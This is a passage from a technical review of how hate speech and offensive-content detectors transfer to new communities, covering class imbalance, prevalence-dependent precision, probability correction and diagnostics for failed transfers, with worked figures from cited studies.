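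For a new category, a moderator would have to write new questions, and there would be no labelled posts to teach the tree how to combine the answers. A fixed rule could replace the tree, such as "flag the post if it targets a group and is hostile to that group". Girón and colleagues chose not to fix a rule because datasets define hate speech differently. A moderator with one written policy doesn't have that problem and could test the rule on a few dozen posts.

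### Leaving a target group out of training

Some new categories are variations on an old one. For example, a hate speech detector may be used on posts that abuse a group absent from its training data, and its existing labels still fit those posts. To test how well it classifies them, researchers remove every post about one group from the training data, train the detector, and score it on posts about that group. The target ceiling is the score of a second detector trained on the same number of posts, with that group included.

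No experiment in *PersonaHate* does exactly this, but some come close. Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3 on machine-written posts about 10, 17 and 34 groups, and its average F1 on four other datasets was 74.3, 75.6 and 77.6 respectively. The training set also grew from 20,000 posts to 67,000, so either the extra posts or the extra groups could explain the gain. With 10,000 posts written by a single language model, going from five groups to 34 raised F1 from 72.4 to 74.7. Using eight language models to write posts about only five groups gave a higher F1 of 76.4. In these figures, variety in the writing mattered at least as much as variety in the groups.

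Zhang and colleagues also took 12 groups for which a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, did badly. Without any training on hate speech, its average F1 on these groups was 28.1. Training on about 2,000 posts about the group being tested raised the average to 55.6, and training on all 67,000 posts raised it to 79.9. The researchers conclude that what a detector learns about one group helps with others. That is plausible, but the full training set included the group being tested and was more than 30 times as large. A direct test would have trained the model only on the other 33 groups.

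Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) tested new targets and new wording more directly in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*. They started from PLEAD, a set of 3,535 posts in which annotators had marked the words that name a target, make a threat or express contempt. Detectors trained on these posts often associated an expression with its usual context. One recognised "should be shot" as a threat in an openly hateful post but missed it in a post that reported what other people believe.

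To break such links, Calabrese and colleagues had language models generate roughly 364,000 posts in which every target appears equally often with every hostile expression. They built eight tests from targets or expressions missing from those posts. The new targets included pregnant women, veterans, Ukrainians and Nepalese people. The detectors had to choose between four kinds of hate and "not hateful". The scores are micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every post has one label.

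| Training data | PLEAD test posts | Eight tests with new targets or expressions |
|---|---|---|
| PLEAD only | Above 75 | 46 to 47 |
| A quarter PLEAD, three quarters balanced posts | 63 or higher | 49 to 50 |

The balanced posts raised the scores on new combinations by only about 3 points. Training on the mixture lowered scores on familiar posts by about 12 points for detectors that only chose a label, but by less than 2 points for detectors that also marked the relevant words. Part of the gap between the two columns comes from wrong labels in the test. An expert who checked 800 of the new test posts judged that only 76% had the right label, so even a perfect detector would score about 76, and the detectors were still far below that.

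### Topics that appear after training

Events also create new categories that a detector must handle. Zhang and colleagues studied this with New-Wave Hate, the dataset with topics such as masks, vaccines and the Capitol riot. They had language models write and label 540 posts about its six topics, then fine-tuned three detectors on them. Llama-3.1-8B's overall F1 rose from 61.0 to 76.7, and its F1 on the worst topic rose from 49.8 to 68.5. The two smaller detectors gained 6.7 and 11.6 points.

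After this training the topics are no longer unseen, though nobody had to label a post from the target. The gain may also come partly from more training on hate speech in general. Fine-tuning the same detectors on 540 posts about older topics would separate that effect from the effect of training on the new topics.

The scores for single topics may be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash found only 1% of the hateful posts about the Capitol riot, which would cap its F1 at 2, but their table gives it 41.4. Either one figure is wrong or the table uses a different average.

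## Accounting for class imbalance

Classes are imbalanced when some have many more examples than others. Imbalance in the training data makes a classifier more likely to predict the common labels. Harmful posts are usually rare on forums, which lowers a detector's precision, so a test set in which half the posts are hateful overstates the precision the detector would have on a forum.

### Larger classes attract errors

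The scores published by Alexander and Wang show the effect of class imbalance in training. Their classifier, which sorts Reddit text into 17 psychiatric conditions and a control group, was trained on 50 single posts for most conditions, 100 for schizophrenia and 300 for control. When they tested it on aggregates, the two larger classes had the lowest precision, at 0.37 and 0.71, while every other class had at least 0.80. These scores imply that about 85 of the 132 errors were aggregates wrongly labelled schizophrenia or control.

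In logistic regression, each class's intercept reflects how common that class was in the training data. If a text fits control and depression equally well, but control had six times as many training posts, the model makes control six times as probable. That is the best guess when the test data have the same class mix as the training data, but control supplied 25% of the training posts and only 6% of the test aggregates.

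Class size only partly explains the wrong labels. The control class had three times as many training posts as schizophrenia but received only about 22 wrong labels, compared with 63 for schizophrenia. Posts about farming or Apple products are easy to distinguish from support-group posts, so few aggregates were close enough to the control class for its size to matter.

In the reverse experiment, which used aggregates for training and single posts for testing, recall rose more clearly with class size. The classes had between 16 and 111 training aggregates. The classifier found 8% of the posts about antisocial personality disorder, the smallest class, and 98% of those about substance use, the largest. Across all 18 classes, the rank correlation between class size and recall, calculated from the published tables, is 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

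The larger classes usually drew on more subreddits too, so they also gave the classifier a wider variety of jargon and topics.

| Subreddits in the class | Number of classes | Average training aggregates | Average recall on single posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 28 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 6 | 51 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 4 | 71 | 0.45 |
| 4 (substance use) | 1 | 111 | 0.98 |
| 6 (control) | 1 | 55 | 0.76 |

Among the six conditions with two subreddits each, recall still rises with size (rank correlation 0.94), but among the six with one subreddit each, the correlation is only 0.14. Six classes are too few to establish whether recall depends on class size. Whatever the explanation, substance use supplied 12% of the training aggregates and received about 41% of the labels, while depression supplied 9% and received about 6%. Training on 16 aggregates from every class would show how much of the pattern is due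 to size.

### Class weights and resampling

The usual remedy is to give each class a weight and multiply the training penalty for its examples by that weight. A common choice is

weight = N / (K × n)

where N is the number of training examples, K the number of classes and n the number of examples in the class. For the single-post classifier, this gives 0.22 for control, 0.67 for schizophrenia and 1.33 for every other condition. Each class then carries the same total penalty, so the model gains nothing by favouring the large ones.

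Resampling changes the data instead. Oversampling repeats examples of the rare class, and undersampling discards examples of the common one. SMOTE, a method from 2002, invents new examples. It takes an example x of the rare class, picks one of its five nearest neighbours x′ in the same class, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

new = x + λ(x′ − x)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With toy embeddings of (1, 0) and (3, 4) and λ = 0.25, the new example is (1.5, 1). Henning, Beluch and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance*, list several further families of methods for language data, including changes to the penalty itself and training in stages, and note that it is hard to find a good one for a particular task.

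*HierSentNet* (2024) measured the effect of class weights on the Davidson tweets, where offensive tweets outnumber hateful ones by about 13 to 1. For a logistic regression, weighting raised recall for hate from 26.6% to 48.5% and F1 for hate by 8.6 points. It also raised the share of offensive tweets mislabelled as hate from 1.5% to 5.0%. Because offensive tweets are so common, about two more of them were mislabelled for every additional hateful tweet found. On HateXplain, whose classes are closer in size, weighting changed macro-F1 by at most 1.8 points.

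*Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection* (Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues, 2022) compares resampling methods on sentences from the Stormfront forum, with about seven harmless sentences for each hateful one. The table gives the results for a BiLSTM, a small neural network that reads a text in both directions, on a test set of 490 sentences, 63 of them hateful.

| Training data (harmless : hateful) | Precision for hate | Recall for hate | F1 for hate |
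|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 7:1 | 25.8 | 79.4 | 38.9 |
| Undersampled, 2:1 | 34.4 | 52.4 | 41.5 |
| Undersampled, 1:1 | 25.0 | 90.5 | 39.2 |
| Oversampled, 1:1 | 33.6 | 60.3 | 43.2 |

Resampling changed recall by 38 points but F1 by about 4. It mostly traded recall against precision, which a moderator can do without retraining the classifier by changing its threshold.

A far larger gain in the same experiments is probably an error. With mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, oversampling raised F1 for hate from 54.3 to 98.0. But the published recall scores for mBERT fit a test set with 121 hateful sentences, not 63. For example, a recall of 42.15% is 51 sentences out of 121. If the model was tested on a different set, some of the sentences in that set may also have been in its training data.

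Leaks of this kind are common with resampling. From a random sample of 300 applications of SMOTE, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* that 37% resample the whole dataset before splitting it. Arango and colleagues found the same mistake, made with duplicated examples, behind a well-known result on the Waseem tweets. Intharah and colleagues also found that new variants beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner in the papers proposing them, but that independent studies see smaller gains when the comparison is with a strong model with a tuned threshold. Their evidence comes from numerical tables, not text, but the comparison they recommend, against class weights and a tuned threshold, would be just as useful for embeddings.

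A threshold tuned on one dataset may not suit another. In *Meta Learning with Language Models*, Vassilev, Jin and Hasan (2023) combined five language models trained on Reddit posts, about a fifth of which were abusive, and chose the threshold that gave the best F1 for abuse on validation data. On test posts from the same dataset, this raised macro-F1 from 0.714 to 0.722. They also applied the threshold to HateCheck, where 69% of the test sentences are hateful. Recall for hateful sentences rose from 0.743 to 0.833, but the share of harmless sentences classified correctly fell from 0.660 to 0.540. Macro-F1 hardly changed, from 0.688 to 0.690.

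### How precision depends on prevalence

A detector's precision depends on its recall r, on its false positive rate f (the share of harmless posts that it flags) and on the prevalence π. Out of N posts, πN are harmful, and the detector catches rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the share of flags that are correct:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

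The table applies this to 10,000 posts and a detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The last row uses the share of hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues estimated for one day on Twitter.

| Prevalence | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.29% | 23 | 499 | 4% |

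The detector is equally good in every row. If a moderator wants at least half the flags to be correct at a prevalence of 1%, the false positive rate has to fall from 5% to 0.8%. Measuring a rate that low takes many harmless posts, because 500 would produce only about four false alarms, and chance could make that number one or eight.

The formula also saves work, because a moderator can measure recall on a collection of harmful posts and the false positive rate on a random sample of harmless ones, then insert the forum's prevalence. The harmless posts have to come from the forum, because the false positive rate is an average over all the harmless posts there.

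Suppose a detector flags 30% of harmless posts that contain swearing and 0.5% of other harmless posts. On a knitting forum where 1% of harmless posts contain swearing, its false positive rate is 0.8%. On a boxing forum where 20% do, it is 6.4%. With a recall of 0.80 and a prevalence of 1% on both forums, precision is about 50% on the knitting forum and 11% on the boxing forum.

Recall can also vary with prevalence if a language model reads many posts at once. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) put long lists of sentences into one prompt for Llama 3 and raised the harmful share from 5% to 50%. Both recall and precision for the harmful sentences improved. Precision is expected to rise with prevalence, but recall is not. Giving the model one post at a time avoids the problem.

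### Scores that move and scores that do not

The next table follows the same detector, with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05, through the other common metrics.

| Prevalence | F1 for harmful posts | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Macro-F1, never flags | Accuracy, never flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

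Accuracy rises as the flags become less reliable, and at 5% and 1% prevalence it is lower than it would be if the classifier never flagged anything. *Model Bias in NLP Application to Hate Speech Classification* (Zagidullina, Patoulidis and Bokstaller, 2021) reported 95% accuracy for BERT on comments of which 92% were not toxic. A classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 92%, and BERT missed more than a third of the toxic comments.

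Recall, the false positive rate, ROC AUC and balanced accuracy are the same in every row. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless posts not flagged, is 0.875 throughout. These metrics are good for comparing detectors across communities with different prevalence, but a moderator cannot tell from them alone how many flags will be wrong.

The macro-F1 of a detector that never flags anything approaches 0.5 when harmful posts are rare and drops well below that when they are common. Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) report this baseline beside their results in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*. They trained a multilingual model on English tweets and then on 2,000 Arabic ones, of which roughly a fifth were hateful. The model scored 0.70 on Arabic tweets from the same collection, but it labeled nearly everything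 in the Arabic version of HateCheck harmless and scored 0.26 there, where never flagging scores 0.23.

More Arabic data made this worse. Another version, first trained on the English DynaHate texts, scored 0.60 on Arabic HateCheck after training on 20 Arabic tweets and 0.31 after 2,000. Röttger and colleagues attribute the drop to the narrow topics of the Arabic collection. Its low share of hate may also have contributed, and training on a balanced sample of the same tweets would test this.

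### Tests at realistic prevalence

Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned small language models on comment removals from 15 subreddits. They then tested their best model, Mistral-NeMo, on samples where moderators had removed only 1%, 5% or 10% of the comments. They used r/changemyview and r/AskReddit, where their models had done best and worst, and averaged the results over 30 random samples. They reported ROC AUC but not precision. The table adds an estimate of precision, calculated from each model's average scores on balanced data from all 15 subreddits.

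| Share removed | ROC AUC, Mistral-NeMo | ROC AUC, GPT-4o | Estimated precision, Mistral-NeMo | Estimated precision, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | – | – | 78% | 76% |
| 10% | 0.781 | 0.683 | 28% | 26% |
| 5% | 0.785 | 0.687 | 16% | 14% |
| 1% | 0.792 | 0.698 | 3% | 3% |

Mistral-NeMo kept its lead over GPT-4o, but this was almost certain because ROC AUC does not depend on prevalence. The models answered only "True" or "False", and for such answers ROC AUC equals balanced accuracy. On balanced data, the fine-tuned models were about 91% accurate on r/changemyview, and the best one was 65% accurate on r/AskReddit, an average of 78%. The new scores therefore probably repeat the earlier results.

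Zhan and colleagues suggest using large models such as GPT-4o for automatic removal because they flag fewer harmless comments. At a prevalence of 5%, close to estimates for large subreddits, about six in seven of GPT-4o's removals would go against the moderators' decisions. Moderators miss many violations, so some of those comments would have broken a rule, but removing them all automatically would still delete a lot of ordinary conversation.

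*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used random samples instead of artificial mixtures. It drew 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries from all those posted on September 21, 2022, and three annotators labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The 0.29% above comes from a later, larger study of the same day, which followed Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct. *HateDay* also counted attacks on political groups, which made up as much as 66% of the hate in German, so the different definitions probably explain part of the gap.

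Across the detectors tested in the HateDay paper, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. The paper concludes that the usual tests greatly overestimate performance in real use. That is right for precision, but the drop doesn't show that the detectors are that much worse at telling hate from harmless text. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the prevalence of hate speech, so 9.4% on HateDay is about 13 times the chance level. On HateCheck, where most sentences are hateful, 87.2% is only about 1.3 times the chance level.

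In their results on human review, reviewing the 10% of tweets with the highest scores would catch between 70% and 90% of the hateful tweets in most of the languages and countries. At a recall of 80% and a prevalence of 0.7%, about 5.6% of the reviewed tweets would be hateful, and the false positive rate would be about 9.5%. On a test set that was half hateful, the same detector would have a precision of 89%.

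The mix of non-hateful tweets also mattered. Offensive tweets that attacked no protected group were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, and they made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in the average sample. The boxing forum had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

Few moderators could review a tenth of all tweets, which for English would be 5.1 million a day. Reviewing 1% would catch only 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. In the later study, the top 3.2% of tweets by score held half of the hateful ones, and a reviewer working through them would find about one hateful tweet in every 22. Tonneau and colleagues simulated this kind of review with the numbers of moderators Twitter had reported, and it prevented 24.5% of users' exposure to hate.

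Natural samples contain few harmful posts, so estimates of recall are uncertain. A sample of 20,000 tweets from Kenya included 31 hateful ones. If a detector caught 70% of those, its true recall could plausibly be from 54% to 86%. Adding hateful posts that annotators found by keyword search would narrow the range but would favour detectors that recognise the same keywords.

### Correcting probabilities for a new prevalence

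If a moderator knows the prevalence on the new forum, a short formula adapts the detector's probabilities without retraining. It works on odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

new odds = old odds × [πₜ / (1 − πₜ)] ÷ [πₛ / (1 − πₛ)]

Here πₛ is the prevalence in the source and πₜ the prevalence in the target. Suppose half the training posts were hateful and the detector gives a post a probability of 0.80, which is odds of 4. On a forum where 5% of posts are hateful, the odds become 4 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.21, a probability of 0.17. At a prevalence of 1%, the probability is 0.04. A post is more likely hateful than not only if its original score is above 0.95 at 5% prevalence, or above 0.99 at 1%.

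With several classes, the same correction multiplies each class's probability by the class's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If Alexander and Wang's single-post classifier gave an aggregate 0.5 for control and 0.3 for depression, adjusting to the class mix of their test set would turn these into 0.12 and 0.68 before rescaling, and the label would change from control to depression.

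With two classes, the formula keeps the posts in the same order, so ROC AUC does not improve. The formula assumes that only the prevalence has changed, not the language within each class, and that the original probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the posts scored 0.80 are harmful.

Resampling breaks calibration because it changes the prevalence that the model learns. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested this with decision-tree ensembles on five datasets. On the most imbalanced one, with 70 common examples to each rare one, undersampling raised the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this largely to the small training sets that undersampling leaves. But the prior correction repaired the calibration without restoring any data, so much of the damage must have come from the altered prevalence.

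The correction did not work for SMOTE, because its synthetic examples also change what the rare class looks like. SMOTE did much less harm, though, adding 0.009 to the average gap. Refitting the probabilities on held-out data reduced the damage by up to 66% with almost no loss in ROC AUC. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which repeated published clinical prediction tasks, also found that corrections for imbalance often made probabilities less accurate, and it recommends checking calibration before deployment.

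When the new prevalence is unknown, it can be estimated from unlabelled posts. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a procedure that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. The procedure starts from the source prevalence, corrects every post's probability with the formula above, and averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate. It then repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing.

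Suppose a detector trained on balanced data gives every post either 0.9 or 0.1, and on the new forum 14% of posts get 0.9. The prevalence estimates run 0.50, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.09, and eventually settle at 0.05. The procedure needs a fully calibrated classifier to reach the true prevalence, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). In experiments recounted in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), the procedure with calibrated probabilities beat two methods that retrain the classifier.

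A simpler estimate uses the share of posts that the detector flags, g. Since g = rπ + f(1 − π), the prevalence is

π = (g − f) / (r − f)

If a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, a forum where it flags 8.75% of posts has a harmful-post prevalence of 5%. When harmful posts are rare, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the false positive rate. If the true prevalence is 1% but the false positive rate on the new forum is 6% instead of 5%, the formula gives 2.3%, more than twice the true value.

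Reading a random sample avoids these assumptions. If a moderator reads 1,000 posts and finds ten harmful ones, the prevalence is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. For a detector with recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05, precision would then be between 7% and 23%.

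## Finding out why a transfer failed and adapting the classifier

A transfer gap measures how much performance a classifier loses in a new community, but the right fix depends on the cause. If the two communities define hate differently, the classifier needs labels from the new one, though unlabelled posts may be enough if members only use different slang. A moderator can check label definitions first, then vocabulary and topic, then whether the hostility is explicit or implicit, and finally language and time period. Definitions come first because they determine what counts as an error in every later check.

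### Checking the labels

The easiest check is to read the posts on which the detector and the labels disagree. Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on COLD, a dataset of comments from the Chinese sites Zhihu and Weibo. They tested it on 500 comments from each of four platforms and reread 192 that it had apparently misclassified. The detector was wrong in 114 cases, 43 were borderline and 35 had a wrong label, so about two in five of the apparent errors are weak evidence against the detector.

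Subjective labels also limit how well any detector can do. Annotators agreed on 92.5% of the Zhihu comments but only 62.5% of those from Tieba, a site made up of topic forums. The detector matched the final labels on 61.8% of the Zhihu comments and 59.2% of the Tieba comments, so it came close to the annotators' level of agreement only on Tieba. The comparison is rough because the annotators also had to separate explicit from implicit offence and the detector did not.

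Two datasets can use the same label for different things. *Exploration and Evaluation of Bias in Cyberbullying Detection with Machine Learning* (Root, Jakubowski and Vanamala, 2024) quotes one definition of cyberbullying that requires repeated harm and another that also requires a victim who cannot easily defend themselves. Someone labelling a single tweet usually can't check either condition, so the labels depend on what each annotator assumes.

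To measure a difference in definitions, two people can relabel about 200 target posts under the source community's written rules. The share of labels that change estimates the concept shift. If the classifier scores well on the relabelled posts, it is applying its old definition correctly and needs to learn the target community's definition. If it still does badly, the failure has another cause.

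Relabelling can also help a classifier transfer. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes relabelling four general datasets so that the labels in all of them cover implicit hate. Detectors trained on the new labels had the highest F1 in 7 of 12 cross-dataset tests. The researchers relabelled the test data too, so part of the gain may come from cleaner test labels.

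### Measuring the distance between communities

Vocabulary overlap, or Jaccard similarity, is the number of words two communities share divided by the number of different words they use in total. If a boxing forum uses only "jab", "round", "ring", "coach" and "destroy", and a knitting forum uses only "yarn", "needle", "round" and "pattern", they share one word out of eight, an overlap of 0.125. Even that word is misleading, because "round" means three minutes of fighting on the boxing forum and a circle of stitches on the knitting forum.

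Proxy A-distance uses a classifier instead. A researcher trains it to tell which community a post came from and measures its error rate ε on new posts. The distance is then

d = 2 × (1 − 2ε)

The distance ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5), to 2, when it is always right. Neither measure needs labels for harm, so a moderator can calculate both before paying for annotation.

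The table gives both distances from COLD for the four platforms that Ren, Zhao and Wang tested. The last column gives balanced accuracy, calculated from their precision and recall.

| Platform | Vocabulary overlap | Proxy A-distance | Share offensive | F1 for offensive comments | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhihu | 0.385 | 0.96 | 46% | 0.561 | 0.61 |
| Tieba | 0.344 | 1.32 | 50% | 0.545 | 0.59 |
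| Weibo | 0.209 | 1.67 | 33% | 0.430 | 0.61 |
| Xiaohongshu | 0.173 | 1.69 | 34% | 0.216 | 0.53 |

On COLD's own test set, the detector had an F1 of 0.792 and a balanced accuracy of 0.83. The distance between COLD and the new Weibo comments was 1.67, which by the usual formula means a classifier could tell them apart with an error rate of about 8%. Part of COLD also came from Weibo, so sharing a platform doesn't guarantee similar text. Ren, Zhao and Wang think the collection dates, topics and text cleaning differed.

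F1 falls steadily as platforms get farther from COLD, and the paper concludes that larger gaps between platforms lead to worse transfer. But offensive comments are also rarer on the two distant platforms, which by itself lowers F1. In balanced accuracy, Weibo does as well as Zhihu despite being much farther from COLD, and only Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app, does worse.

Root and colleagues found no sign that unfamiliar words explained why their classifiers did worse on other datasets. They trained decision-tree ensembles on word counts from each of three Twitter datasets and tested them on the other two. Macro-F1 fell by 0.222 on average, and by 0.17 to 0.39 across the six train-test pairs. The drop tended to be slightly smaller when the share of unknown words was higher, but the correlation was weak (−0.22).

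That correlation is much less certain than its p-value of 0.016 implies, because the roughly 120 results behind it come from only six pairs of datasets. The datasets also differ in ways that could hide an effect of vocabulary. About 83% of the tweets in one count as cyberbullying, compared with 5% in another. Root and colleagues estimate that a program collected and labelled about 25,000 of the 48,000 tweets in the first dataset by searching for words typical of each class.

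Neither study is strong enough to settle how much vocabulary matters. Distance is most useful as a warning, because a moderator who sees a large value can expect problems but can't tell what kind. Zhan and colleagues' similarity measures were no better at picking a source subreddit. A more direct test of vocabulary's effect is to compare the error rates on target posts with several unknown words and those with none.

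Topic needs a separate check, because two communities can share most of their words and still discuss different things. A moderator can sort the detector's false alarms by topic. If most are about one topic, the detector has learned to treat that topic as a sign of hate. For example, a detector trained on the Waseem dataset flagged harmless tweets about football.

### Separating explicit from implicit hostility

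A detector can have a good average score even if it catches slurs but misses sarcasm. To check for this, a moderator can mark each harmful test post as explicit or implicit and calculate recall for each group.

Results from the Chinese platforms suggest how much style matters. Weibo and Xiaohongshu are almost equally far from COLD, but 51% of the offensive comments on Weibo were implicit, compared with 86% on Xiaohongshu. The detector found 34% of the offensive comments on Weibo and 14% on Xiaohongshu. One comment it missed told someone to carry a coffin with them since they would die eventually, which contains no insult that a word list would catch.

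A detector trained on implicit hate can also miss explicit hate. In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026) trained models on one style and tested them on the other within each of four datasets. BERT trained on implicit hate found 49% of the explicit hate in one dataset and 44% in another, but 77% and 88% in the other two. So how much a detector misses depends on the dataset as well as the style of hate.

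Classifiers can recognise explicit hate in languages very different from the one they were fine-tuned on. Bokaei and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on Persian recognised a French post that combined a racial insult with a death wish. A model fine-tuned on Spanish caught Chinese posts that openly insulted feminists, but it missed one that attacked women by alluding to an emperor's ruined reputation. A model fine-tuned on Korean did much better on such posts. Bokaei and colleagues found these examples by reading individual posts, so the examples illustrate the pattern but don't show how often it holds.

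### Language and period

Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 separately on hate speech data in 14 languages and tested every version on every language. They limited the larger datasets to about 9,000 training posts, half of them hateful, so that English would not do best just because it had more data. The table shows some of their F1 scores with the target ceilings.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Target ceiling | Transfer gap |
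|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 78 | 94 | 16 |
| English | Spanish | 74 | 90 | 16 |
| English | German | 69 | 90 | 21 |
| Urdu | Hindi | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Urdu | Bengali | 79 | 79 | 0 |
| Indonesian | Persian | 79 | 80 | 1 |
| Turkish | Arabic | 58 | 91 | 33 |
| Bengali | French | 51 | 94 | 43 |

Similarity in grammar and other language features was the best predictor tested of which pairs transfer well, with a rank correlation with F1 of 0.46. Overlap between the years in which the posts were collected came next, at 0.35, and difference in dataset size was weakly correlated, at −0.19. Language similarity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, and some unrelated pairs, such as Indonesian and Persian, transfer well.

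The correlations use raw F1, so they also reflect how easy each target is to classify. Using transfer gaps instead would remove that effect. Language similarity is also hard to separate from shared data sources. The English, French, Spanish and German posts all came from one compilation covering 2016 to 2023, so those four languages have similar data as well as similar grammar.

Ren and colleagues tried to use subtraction to work out how much of an offensive language detector's transfer loss came from the dataset and how much from the language. When the detector moved from OLID to the English part of MLMA, macro-F1 fell by 0.364, and they attributed all of this to the dataset because the language was the same. It fell by a further 0.065 on the French part and 0.177 on the Arabic part, which they attributed to language. They concluded that the dataset matters far more than the language.

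Measuring how far scores fall below the target ceilings reverses that conclusion. The table uses the best of the three models trained on OLID and MLMA together as a rough ceiling, and includes the score of a detector that flags everything.

| MLMA test set | Imported detector | Flags everything | Rough ceiling | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.431 | 0.47 | 0.538 | 0.11 |
| French | 0.366 | 0.44 | 0.637 | 0.27 |
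| Arabic | 0.254 | 0.42 | 0.680 | 0.43 |

Changing the dataset alone lowered performance by about 0.11. Also changing the language lowered it by a further 0.16 for French and 0.32 for Arabic. The French and Arabic posts may also differ from the English ones in topic, so the further drops may not be due to language alone.

Ren and colleagues believe that class balance affects transfer between languages more than the distance between them does. Their evidence is that training on the target language helped Arabic most and English least, and that Arabic has the largest share of harmless posts and English the smallest. But ranking the three languages by distance from English gives the same order, so this experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

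A classifier can fail over time even when the community and language stay the same. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models on hate speech from each year between 2017 and 2022, and their macro-F1 rose and fell considerably. It also gave 20 models sentences with and without newly coined words, and six changed their label more than 10% of the time. A moderator can run a similar test by replacing a familiar insult with its current slang equivalent and counting how many labels change.

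### Labels from a language model, then from people

Once a moderator knows that the detector needs to learn from the target community, the main cost is labelling. Shubeli and colleagues tested how far a language model can replace human annotators. They trained BERT on each of three datasets (Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain) and transferred it to the other two, giving six transfers. Each target had a pool of 2,671 to 5,000 posts, and the researchers hid each post's label until they counted it as bought.

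The simplest method was self-training. BERT labelled the target posts, and the researchers retrained it on the posts it labelled with a probability of at least 0.85, repeating this up to six times. The mean ROC AUC fell from 0.672 to 0.647. When a detector's confident labels are wrong, retraining on them reinforces its mistakes. On the two transfers from HatEval, none of BERT's labels reached the 0.85 threshold.

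Their better method used Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, as a teacher. They ran it on every post with ten differently worded prompts and averaged its probabilities. They then fine-tuned BERT on the posts to which the teacher gave a clear answer, which raised the mean AUC to 0.861. The teacher scored 0.874, but BERT takes much less compute to run on every new post.

Finally, they added human labels in batches of 200, up to 2,000. They tested several hybrids, which differed in how they made the first machine labels and in which posts people labelled next. The table gives the AUC for each transfer. "First gain" is the number of human labels at which a hybrid first beat the best method that used no human labels.

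| Source → target | BERT, no adaptation | Self-training | Teacher's labels | Teacher alone | Best hybrid, 2,000 labels | First gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson → HatEval | 0.704 | 0.635 | 0.771 | 0.799 | 0.871 | 400 |
| HateXplain → HatEval | 0.655 | 0.573 | 0.767 | 0.799 | 0.865 | 600 |
| Davidson → HateXplain | 0.690 | 0.715 | 0.849 | 0.877 | 0.903 | 800 |
| HatEval → HateXplain | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.844 | 0.877 | 0.899 | 800 |
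| HatEval → Davidson | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.967 | 0.945 | 0.972 | 200 |
| HateXplain → Davidson | 0.612 | 0.585 | 0.966 | 0.945 | 0.971 | 200 |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.647 | 0.861 | 0.874 | 0.914 | 200–800 |

The mean of 0.914 is slightly too high because Shubeli and colleagues picked the best hybrid for each transfer by its test score. The hybrids added about 0.07 on HatEval but only 0.005 on the Davidson targets, which is too little to justify 2,000 labels.

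The teacher's labels helped most when there were few human labels, as the mean scores below show. People labelled randomly chosen posts in both cases.

| Human labels | Human labels only | Teacher's labels and human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 |

Choosing which posts to label helped much less. At 200 labels, the selection rules differed by less than 0.01. Sending annotators the posts on which BERT and the teacher disagreed most did uncover more of the teacher's mistakes. The teacher was wrong on 39.7% of those posts, compared with 25.5% of random ones. On HateXplain, choosing the posts with the teacher's least confident predictions produced the first gain at 800 labels, while random selection needed 1,200 or 1,600. A moderator who labels random posts can also estimate prevalence directly, which a selected sample doesn't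 allow.

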